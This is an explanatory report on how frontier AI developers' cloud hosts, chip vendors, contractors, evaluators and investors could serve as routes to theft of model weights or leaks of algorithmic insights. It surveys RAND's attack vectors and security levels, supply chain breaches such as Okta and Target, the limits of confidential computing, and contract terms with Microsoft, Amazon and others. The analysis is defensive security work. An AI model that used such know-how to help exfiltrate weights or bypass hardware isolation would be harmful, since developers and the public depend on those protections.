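# Outside partners of frontier AI developers as a route to stolen model weights

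## Model weights and the outside parties that handle them

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models of their time. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer, so both criminals and foreign governments have reason to steal them.

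Developers rent data centres, buy chips and servers, pay contractors to label data, let outside evaluators test models before release, and raise money from investors who want information about what they are funding. A partner here means any organisation outside the developer that handles its models, machines, data or confidential information. Every partner adds to the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker could try to get in. How much it adds depends on what it handles. A firm that owns the machines a model runs on adds more than a fund that receives quarterly figures.

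### What weights are, and how large

A language model turns text into numbers and puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The architecture fixes the order of these operations, and the weights are the values that they multiply by and add. Training starts from more or less random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them until the model predicts its training text well. Together, the weights hold everything the model has learned, though any single weight means little by itself.

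A model's storage size is its number of weights multiplied by the bytes each weight takes up. One trillion weights take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each, which is a common format. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND said that frontier models were in the range of terabytes and that it expected them to grow substantially.

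RAND considers the large size of model weights an advantage for the defender, because large copies are easier to notice and block. Copying one terabyte over a network takes about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit per second, but some 93 days under an egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time) of one megabit per second. Size matters much less to a thief standing beside the machine, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, has staff carry the weights on encrypted physical media when a legitimate transfer would exceed the egress limit.

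### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and the developer cannot shut off a copy on someone else's machines. The thief also avoids nearly all of the expense of producing the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model. These 2024 figures are dated, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to use one. According to RAND, a thief would otherwise need only hardware for inference, which is the running of a trained model to answer requests, and knowledge of the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

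Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, pointed out that a thief can also strip out the safety training that a developer put in before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likens stolen weights to openly published ones, except that they may have none of the mitigations that responsible publishers apply and are held by people with no reputation or customers to lose. Law is a weak remedy, especially against a thief, who has not agreed to a licence. Users allegedly put Meta's openly published models to military use, against the terms of the licence, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says this showed how little legal terms protect weights that are already public.

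According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their day have leaked irreversibly. It refers to press accounts of a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A thief gets only the stolen model, which becomes outdated as the developer trains better ones.

### The life of a copy

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect model weights: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public service through an API (the interface through which customers' programs send requests), and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own. Each setting needs its own copies, so the weights are stored in more than one place.

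During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The training software periodically saves a complete snapshot to storage so that the run can resume after a crash. If the developer rents the cluster, a cloud host owns the building and the machines. If the developer installs its own machines in a shared data centre, another company owns the building and controls the doors and power, but not the computers. In both arrangements, other companies wrote much of the underlying software, including the firmware in the chips, the drivers, and many of the open-source libraries that the training code calls.

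In storage, a developer can encrypt the snapshots and keep the keys in a separate system. This protects against a technician who steals a disk, but not against anyone who can obtain the keys, so it matters who runs the key system. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, although she expected this to become less common. Copies are sent from storage to the sites that will serve the model, which may belong to a different host from the one that trained it. Encryption also works well during this transfer, because the network operators carrying the data do not need to read it.

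Weights are harder to protect during inference because an accelerator has to read them to compute with them, so the serving software must load them into memory and something must decrypt them. Thiergart and colleagues want decryption to happen only inside the accelerator, and they ask for tamper protection around the cores and memory because the data there is unencrypted during computation. They list training, inference, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and mechanistic interpretability (research into a model's inner workings) as the work that needs direct access to the weights. Confidential computing is meant to protect data while it is in use, with hardware that isolates it so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that the industry and government experts they consulted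 ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's tasks.

A popular model also needs many sets of serving machines, each with a full copy of the weights, often in buildings the developer does not own. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that a model used only internally is likely no easier to steal than a publicly deployed one, and possibly harder. The number and location of the copies may be part of the reason. Internal models can still be more valuable to a thief, because they include versions without safeguards that developers build for testing. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues for guarding such models first.

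Weights also remain in backups, old snapshots, and fine-tuned variants that a research team made for one experiment. A copy that someone forgot on a host's storage is as useful to a thief as the one in service. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route and recommends that developers concentrate all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

### Who the partners are

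Five classes of partner cover most of the relationships. The entries below describe the usual arrangement, from which individual contracts depart.

| Partner class | What it usually touches | Worst direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | The buildings and machines; encrypted weights in storage; plaintext weights in memory during training and inference, unless hardware isolation holds | Theft of weights |
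| Hardware vendors (chips, servers, firmware) | The machines before delivery, and afterwards through updates and repairs; normally no weights | Theft of weights, by way of a flaw or an implant in the machine |
| Data-labelling and other contractors | Training data and instructions; queries to models, some of them unreleased | Unauthorised use of a model; leakage of training methods |
| Evaluators, private and governmental | Mostly queries, often to unreleased models or to versions with fewer safeguards; sometimes internals | Unauthorised use; theft of weights where the evaluator holds a copy |
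| Investors | Documents, forecasts and briefings | Leakage of algorithmic insights and business plans |

A company can appear in two rows, as when a cloud host also owns shares in the developer. It then has both an operator's access to the machines and a shareholder's claim to information.

Evaluators vary more than any other class of partner, and three terms describe how deep their access goes. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see or change some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the weights. Different kinds of partner can have the same grade of access. RAND's description of an ordinary public API includes both word probabilities and fine-tuning by customers, which gives any paying customer grey-box access. White-box access does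 not require giving the evaluator a copy of the weights. RAND recommends that even a developer's own authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an evaluator could use the same kind of interface on the developer's premises.

### Three losses that reports confuse

News reports tend to use "breach" for several kinds of event, including theft of weights and unauthorised use. In a theft of weights, somebody copies the weights out of the systems meant to hold them (exfiltration) and then has the model. In unauthorised use, somebody sends requests to a model without permission, but the weights stay where they were. This can do serious harm while it lasts, but the developer can read the logs and close the account. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. According to the public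 account of the case, this was unauthorised use.

The third loss concerns algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which work at once, a stolen insight yields nothing without computing power, data and skilled engineers, but it can then improve every model the thief trains. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in making models useful, though no model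 to run.

Model weights and research insights also leak in different ways. An egress limit that would stretch the transfer of a terabyte over three months can't stop someone from sharing an idea in conversation. The experts in that study feared that some of the most important insights could get out this way, for instance at a party. Investors and contractors are well placed to leak such insights, though they may never have access to a server that holds weights.

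Smaller losses can still help an attacker steal or use the weights. Knowledge of the architecture makes stolen weights easier to run, and details of a developer's systems help an attacker choose targets. Repeated queries allow distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first. RAND lists distillation as a route to weight theft, although it produces new weights rather than a copy of the originals. Anyone who has the weights can also work out some of the developer's methods from them.

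### Measuring protection

RAND defined five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), each describing the rough size of an attack, and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level should stop an attack of the operational capacity with the same number.

| Capacity | Rough size of the operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1: can likely stop them |
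| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets | SL2: can likely stop most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely stop them |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely stop most standard operations |
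| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

RAND's claims weaken towards the bottom of the table, and for SL5 it claims only that the protection would plausibly work. RAND based the levels on workshops with experts and interviews with 32 of them, not on trials in which teams attacked real systems, and it does not regard the levels as a compliance standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel scale for insights, so a developer can be at one level for its weights and a lower one for its know-how.

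OC3 is difficult to apply to partners. RAND's definition refers to insiders "within the organization" and gives a senior researcher as its example. A technician at a cloud host works for another company, yet may have closer physical access to the weights than most of the developer's employees. Whether SL3 covers that technician depends on how one reads "insider", and developers have an interest in the answer.

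### Where developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the most recent public estimate, which puts frontier developers at about SL3 with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for instance, said in a February 2026 risk report that it allows only approved programs to run and limits outgoing bandwidth, although it enforces the limit in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The essay cites no audit for its overall estimate, and some of its evidence fits that estimate poorly. Besides the Mythos case, it lists a misconfigured website system that revealed Mythos's existence early and an accidental exposure of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it takes these lapses as signs of a low baseline. None of them was a theft of weights, but they suggest that a developer can have strong controls around its weights and ordinary ones elsewhere.

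A year earlier, Thiergart had estimated that most leading developers were between a finished SL2 and a solid SL3, with some "at a much lower security point". She called this her own estimate, since companies do not publish their security levels. If both informal estimates are right, the industry moved by less than one level in a year.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found security measures for weights in 11 of the 12 frontier safety policies that companies had published by December 2025. The exception was Naver, the South Korean internet company. A policy records only what a company intends, however, and those intentions vary. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protection against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

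None of these sources rates any developer at SL5. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, wants to make that level possible by 2028 or 2029. Its technical group includes data-centre operators as well as the developers' own security engineers. If the SL3 estimate is right, a typical developer's defences cannot be expected to stop a determined intelligence agency, even if its partners have no weaknesses. Both estimates treat the developer as a single unit and give no separate figure for the hosts and suppliers whose buildings, machines and software the weights pass through.

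## What expert threat models say about outside parties

A threat model lists the ways an attacker could reach something valuable (attack vectors) and estimates who could use each one. RAND's 2024 report on model weights includes a detailed public threat model for frontier AI. It describes 38 attack vectors in nine categories, and an attacker can use many of these vectors through a partner.

### How RAND built its model

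RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more were former employees of such companies. The other fourteen were six government national-security staff, six security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats. People who had worked for developers therefore had a large part in describing the risk from partners. RAND lists no separate group from cloud hosts or chip makers, although some of the industry experts may have worked for one.

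The study collected candidate attack vectors from interviews and the literature, then looked for real attacks of each kind. It kept a vector if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. Outsiders cannot check this testimony, which mostly concerns advanced state attacks.

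The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each of the five operational capacities. Scores run from 1, meaning a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, to 5, meaning more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points. They assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further attacks are needed to obtain them. The scores therefore do not estimate how likely a frontier developer is to lose its weights. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the published figures are rough averages of their responses.

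Co-author Dan Lahav is chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's page about the report. He has a commercial interest in the subject, as is common among security experts, which is a reason to look at the evidence behind each vector as well as the score.

### Attack routes that run through partners

Supply chain attacks, one of RAND's nine categories, involve partners by definition. The attacker targets a supplier instead of the developer, or a government uses law or a secret agreement to make the supplier help. The category has three vectors: services and equipment the developer uses, outside code it builds into its software, and vendors with access to the developer's information.

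Services and equipment include accelerators, log-in systems, chat software, printers and the wiring in the walls. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ gained access to 366 companies through Okta, a firm that manages log-ins for other businesses, and it had entered Okta through one of Okta's vendors. At least some members of Lapsus$ were teenagers, so intelligence agencies are not the only attackers who can use this route. An attacker can also control the supplier. American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to obtain classified information from dozens of countries over several decades.

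Outside code is a particular problem for AI developers because their software depends on so many open-source packages. In December 2022, someone slipped a malicious package into preview versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, and it extracted sensitive data from machines that installed it. RAND suggests that because AI software is poorly secured, attacking it may take less skill in finding flaws than attacking other software, though it takes more knowledge of machine learning.

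Vendors with access range from a company that stores the developer's code all year to an expert who comes once to configure servers. Attackers based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to enter the US Office of Personnel Management's systems, and the breach affected tens of millions of background-check records. The operation that planted the Stuxnet malware in Iran's nuclear programme reportedly set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz plant. It also attacked five vendors beforehand.

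Other categories also include routes through partners. Under stolen credentials, RAND notes that third-party auditors may have privileged access to internal networks, so a thief who takes over an auditor's account can continue the attack from inside. The same applies to an evaluator with an account on a developer's systems. The attackers who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first hacked its heating and ventilation contractor, then used that firm's connection to Target's network. Under physical access, RAND warns that attackers could exploit any service whose staff can enter a room with a sensitive device, even if their work has nothing to do with it. Attackers posing as night cleaners once installed keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank.

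The category called human intelligence covers attacks on people and on the organisation's leadership. Its scores show how much the answer depends on the attacker:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation, such as an investment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
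| Access that the organisation's leaders approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

On these estimates, a criminal syndicate (OC3) has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting useful help through a bribe. RAND writes mainly about the developer's own employees here, but an attacker could also bribe a technician at a cloud host, whom the developer did not hire and does not observe at work. The attacker can hide who is paying and why, and can choose a story that suits the target's beliefs.

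### What each security level asks of partners

RAND normally places a defence in the lowest security level at which the matching attacker could use the vector (a score above 1). The requirements for partners therefore increase with the attackers' capability.

| Level | Main demands concerning partners |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Check the reputation of important software before using it; a standard cloud provider is acceptable |
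| SL2 | Review every new vendor and supplier; hold them to the developer's own security requirements |
| SL3 | Confirm that suppliers who could reach sensitive material are as secure as the developer; give no third-party service access to the weights; share no machine that holds weights with other customers |
| SL4 | Use confidential computing where it is available; keep all third parties away from the weights and the protected machines around them; audit hardware; vet investors |
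| SL5 | Build software and hardware internally or take them only from extremely reliable sources, such as a short list from the national security community |

At SL1 and SL2, using a cloud host improves security because a large provider's guarded data centre is safer than most companies' own server rooms. At SL3, the developer needs a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, and the developer or a high-end security firm must provide the physical guarding instead of the building's owner. At SL4, RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet the isolation rules, though a more specialised service might. RAND rules out any cloud arrangement that does not give the developer's hardware at least a separate room.

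The SL3 rule on matching security applies to any provider whose employees, code or services could access sensitive material, including material other than weights. Read strictly, it requires an SL3 developer to use SL3 contractors. This is harder to achieve because suppliers have suppliers of their own. SL4 calls for software that meets the third level of SLSA, a scheme for showing how a piece of software was built. SLSA does not cover the other packages the software relies on, so someone has to check those packages and their own dependencies separately. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict SL4 review. It also considers accelerators and network cards a particularly large gap in hardware auditing.

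The ban on third-party access is difficult to interpret. SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 bars all third parties from accessing the weights or the protected machines. Yet SL3 also permits cloud storage and requires an elite outside team to attack the system, given its design, code and employee credentials. These rules are consistent if "access" means being able to read the weights, rather than owning the building or testing the defences. Under that reading, a host whose administrators could read a serving machine's memory would break the rule, as would an evaluator with its own copy of the weights.

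Confidential computing is meant to prevent hosts from stealing model weights by technical means. RAND sets three conditions for it: the protected area inside the chip must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be created there and never leave, and only audited, signed code may run there, with the model's answers as its only output. In mid-2024, the versions for accelerators failed the first condition because they did not protect against physical attack, a weakness that people with physical access to the machine are best placed to exploit.

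SL5 goes further and keeps weights either in a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof modules that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. "Securing AI Model Weights" identified no existing module of this kind and said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also called for such modules in on-premises deployments, so that customers would have the hardware but be unable to copy the weights.

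### Why investors appear in a security standard

RAND warns that an attacker can use an innocent-looking investment or grant to gain financial or legal leverage over a developer, and later use that leverage to force or trick the company into giving access. In one of its examples, an investor promotes a collaboration with another institution, which brings that institution's software into the company. The developer may never realise that anything is wrong. As a real case of abused business relations, the report cites the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used its legitimate dealings with American companies to steal trade secrets, although Huawei was a business partner in that case, not an investor.

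The scores explain why vetting starts at SL4. Leverage attacks rate 1 for every attacker up to criminal syndicates, 3 for ordinary state operations and 5 for the strongest state operations. Investing is slow and expensive, so it suits states better than criminal groups. The report suggests using the US government's rules on foreign ownership, control or influence to decide whom to vet, though officials wrote those rules for another purpose.

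Vetting investors is meant to prevent pressure on the company and does little to limit what a legitimate investor learns. It also works best before the investment, because a developer has fewer options if it discovers a hostile backer behind a fund that already holds a large stake. The fund's own investors can also change after it invests. RAND gives no example of weights being stolen through an investor, so the case for vetting is based on espionage elsewhere and on the experts' estimates.

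### Why one weak copy matters

RAND argues that different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the weights, so the weights are only as safe as the least protected path. If a developer protects its main systems well but a less secure copy exists somewhere, the thief takes that copy. At Uber, attackers found user data in backups that the company kept in a less secure environment outside its production systems.

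The same argument applies to categories of attack, so money spent on stopping malicious code does not make up for a building that strangers can walk into or a technician who takes bribes. RAND recommends independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Layers help because a thief has to get through all of them. If two independent barriers on the same path each fail one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. But layers protect only the path they are on, so a copy of the weights on an evaluator's server has only the evaluator's defences around it, even if the developer has eight layers of its own.

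Copies held by partners are also harder to find. Under SL2, the developer must control or regularly search for stray copies across its own network, but that search would not reach a partner's storage. From SL3 up, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each deliberate copy, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. These rules can stop a copy from leaving the developer, but once a partner has it, the developer has to rely on what the partner reports about it.

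### Adding up several partners

An example with invented figures shows how the risks from several partners combine. Suppose a developer has five partners, and a determined attacker's yearly chances of stealing the weights through them are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent. If the attacker tries all five and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.885. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 11.5 per cent, slightly less than the sum of 12 per cent because more than one may succeed in the same year.

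An attacker may prefer to try only the most promising path, since every attempt risks discovery and may expose a secret flaw that the attacker wanted to use elsewhere. The chance is then 5 per cent. The two kinds of attacker respond differently to the same defence:

| Change | Attacker tries all five paths | Attacker tries only the best path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 5% |
| Cut the 5% path to 1% | 7.8% | 3% |
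| Remove both 1% partners | 9.7% | 5% |
| Double every chance | 22.0% | 10% |
| Add a 4% chance of a shared flaw that opens every path | 15.0% | 8.8% |

Securing the least secure partner reduces risk more than dropping the two safest ones, against either attacker. Dropping the two safest does nothing against the attacker who picks the best path. Once the worst path falls from 5 to 1 per cent, that attacker's best path is the one at 3 per cent, so further work on the same partner doesn't help against that attacker until the next partner improves. A developer has to know which path is the 5 per cent one, and experts find that figure the hardest to give.

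The paths are seldom independent in practice, because several partners may use the same log-in provider, server firmware or brand of accelerator. If the five yearly chances are correct and the paths tend to open together, the total falls below 11.5 per cent. In the extreme case, where whatever opens a harder path also opens all the easier ones, it is 5 per cent. But people who judge partners one at a time are likely to leave shared flaws out of their figures. The last row of the table adds a 4 per cent chance of such a flaw, which raises the total to 15 per cent. Improvements at a single partner do not remove that part of the risk. The Okta breach, which involved 366 companies, came from a shared flaw of this type.

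The sum is also too low because states have capabilities that outsiders don't know about. RAND's national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also keep flaws and tools ready for repeated use, so an additional attack takes them far fewer resources than an outsider would estimate. If this doubles each of the five chances, the total rises to 22 per cent. It may also change the ranking of the partners. For example, if a state has a hidden way into a chip that everybody considered safe, the developer has spent its money protecting against the wrong route.

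### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as malicious code and stolen passwords, but their answers varied widely on supply chain attacks, physical access, human intelligence and unusual routes into networks, where most of the risk from partners lies. The experts also agreed more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do. RAND's estimates are therefore least settled for state attacks through a supplier.

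Expert opinion on defences followed the same pattern. Experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and had some disagreement about the details of SL3. For the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The stricter restrictions on hosts and suppliers would add little protection if the first group is right, and would at best delay those states if the second is.

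Experts disagreed about two measures that directly affect partners, access limits and egress limits. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. A large host with rotating staff would struggle to meet that limit unless technology kept those staff from reading the weights. Supporters of egress limits considered them a very useful barrier that barely affects legitimate work, while opponents thought them both ineffective and harmful. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is the next strategic step, and generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk.

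In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, experts found it easier to agree on which measures belong in a security level than on which ones improve security most. The report therefore gives little help to a developer that can afford only half of the SL4 measures and must choose the ones most relevant to its partners.

### Know-how follows other routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights. They held a workshop in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten in person and ten working remotely in their own time, and added follow-up interviews and a literature search. They identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. These levels are meant to be used in addition to a suitable security level for the weights.

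The two studies differ most on weak attackers. In the study of weights, bribery scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals. In the study of insights, participants rated human intelligence and lapses by the defender's own people as highly feasible at every capacity from OC1 to OC5. An amateur can remember an idea but would struggle to steal terabytes of weights.

Contractors are a greater concern for know-how than for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the risk generally rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with an insight. Many techniques are useful only once they reach engineers and IT staff, so a developer cannot just keep them within a small research group. The main remedy they propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few individuals know the whole. ISL3 adds supply chain checks, formal classes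 of sensitive data and insider threat programmes. ISL4 and ISL5 include dividing work among suppliers so that none sees too much, vetting staff to government standards and restricting researchers' travel and communication.

The paper lists several properties that decide how easily an insight leaks, including its size, how many people need it and where it exists. These properties also help in assessing partners that the report on weights treats mainly as a source of pressure. An investor's briefing may reveal a compact idea on a single slide, and a labelling firm's instructions may show what behaviour a developer is training for. Denying investors and labelling firms access to the weights does not prevent these leaks.

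Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to measure how much damage the theft of a particular insight would do, and they leave developers to decide which insights need protection. The same leak through a contractor can be trivial or serious, depending on whether the buyer has the means to use what was leaked.

### What expert judgement can establish

Experts can establish that a route exists. RAND cites real attacks for the vast majority of its attack vectors, and the Okta and Target breaches show that entry through a supplier is realistic. Experts can also say with some confidence what weak attackers can do, since people from different backgrounds largely agreed on it.

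Expert threat models don't show how often each kind of partner fails. Their cases are publicly known attacks, mostly from outside AI, and they include no count of the suppliers that withstood attack. Their scores assume a company at SL1, well below the roughly SL3 that informal estimates give frontier developers, and simply scaling the scores down would not correct for the difference.

The vectors also do not correspond to the classes of partner. A cloud host falls under services and equipment, together with printers and chat software, though only the host has the weights on its machines. The score for that vector would therefore not show how dangerous hosts are, alone or compared with evaluators. It would take an experiment to find out whether a host's technician could read weights from a running accelerator, while contracts determine the rights that a host, contractor or investor holds.

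## What contracts and official inquiries show partners may see or hold

Developers and their partners keep most of their contracts confidential. The public learns about them from announcements, press reports and the prospectuses that companies publish before selling shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and does not plan to list its shares until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The most useful documents for OpenAI are therefore its announcements with Microsoft.

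A contract shows what a partner has a right to, which may differ from what its staff can access. A company can hold a licence to use weights it has not yet received. A company that only rents out machines may have no right to the model, even though the weights are in its buildings whenever the model runs there. Microsoft has legal rights in OpenAI's weights. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, and the reported terms cover only computing capacity.

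### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement between the companies that divides OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) into two groups. Part of the agreement depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies define as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim.

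| | Research IP | Other IP in models and products |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Confidential development methods; models intended only for internal deployment or research | Model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, data-centre hardware and software |
| When Microsoft's rights end (October 2025 terms) | When the panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first | After 2032, including models developed after AGI |

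According to the announcement, "research IP does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" and "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights". This exclusion takes weights out of the group in which Microsoft's rights end sooner, though it is easy to misread as a limit on Microsoft. The commentator Lockwood found the distinction unclear and asked whether Microsoft keeps rights to both groups on different terms. That is the most natural reading, although the announcement attaches the 2032 date to "models and products" and gives no separate date for weights.

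The announcement counts OpenAI's "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, so the weights of an unreleased model are probably research IP and those of a released model probably are not. Under the October terms, Microsoft had rights to both research and non-research IP.

The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would face limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The two companies therefore expected that Microsoft might build its own models with OpenAI's technology. Engineers doing that work would need to study that technology directly, while a host that only runs a finished model would not.

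Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says it keeps "a license to OpenAI IP for models and products through 2032", which is now non-exclusive. The announcement does not mention weights or research methods. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) adds that the companies dropped the clause under which AGI could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. It also reports that Microsoft will have a non-exclusive licence after 2032, whereas the companies' announcement makes the licence non-exclusive now and extends it only through 2032.

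OpenAI told the newspaper that it had set up a process to "no longer transfer frontier research IP", except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. This is the best public evidence that Microsoft had received research material and not just the right to it, because a company can only wind down transfers it has been making. The exception probably covers the weights of released models, which Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, must load to run them. If so, the change limits leaks of algorithmic insights more than it reduces the risk of weight theft.

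Neither announcement sets out security requirements for Microsoft, limits the number of copies it may keep, or explains what happens to those copies when the licence ends. The full contracts may cover these points. Know-how can also pass between the companies through joint work, and engineers will remember much of it after the transfers stop. In a statement issued before the April amendment, Microsoft and OpenAI described "deep technical integration" and close work across research, engineering and product development. The April announcement adds that they are collaborating on new chips.

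### OpenAI's other hosts

The Irish Times describes Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. The October 2025 agreement loosened this exclusivity. OpenAI had to keep its API products on Azure, except when serving US national security customers, but could run its other products on any cloud. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

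Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to serve all its products through any cloud provider, though they normally have to launch on Azure first. The Irish Times expected this to clear the way for a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, under which Amazon's cloud would offer Frontier, OpenAI's product for running AI agents. It also mentioned Google's cloud as a possible source of sales for OpenAI.

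Under these terms, Microsoft almost certainly holds OpenAI's weights, Amazon probably does and Google may. The inferences about Amazon and Google are based on where OpenAI is allowed to sell its products, which is weaker evidence than a record of where the models run. A cloud company can sell access to a model without storing its weights by passing each request to machines that someone else operates.

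Using several hosts gives OpenAI more bargaining power and leaves it less exposed to a failure at any one of them. It also creates a security risk, because another company may hold a copy of the weights.

### Anthropic's hosts

Other companies own most of the buildings and hardware that Anthropic uses. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

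Several press reports describe the main contracts in the prospectus. In Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* covers the three large cloud companies, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms of the SpaceX contract. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report on two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. The table's last column is a judgement based on these terms.

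| Operator | Reported arrangement | Does it hold weights at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036; Anthropic trains and runs Claude in Amazon's data centres | Yes |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033; supplies its own chips and sells Claude through its cloud | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion; supplies computing and sells Claude through its cloud | Very likely |
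| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 for Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns; full capacity expected in December 2026 | Likely |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion together for Nvidia chips, through 2033 and 2034 respectively | Possibly, depending on when the capacity starts |

The *Wall Street Journal* gave lower figures for Google ($111 billion) and Microsoft ($31 billion), but the list of hosts is the same.

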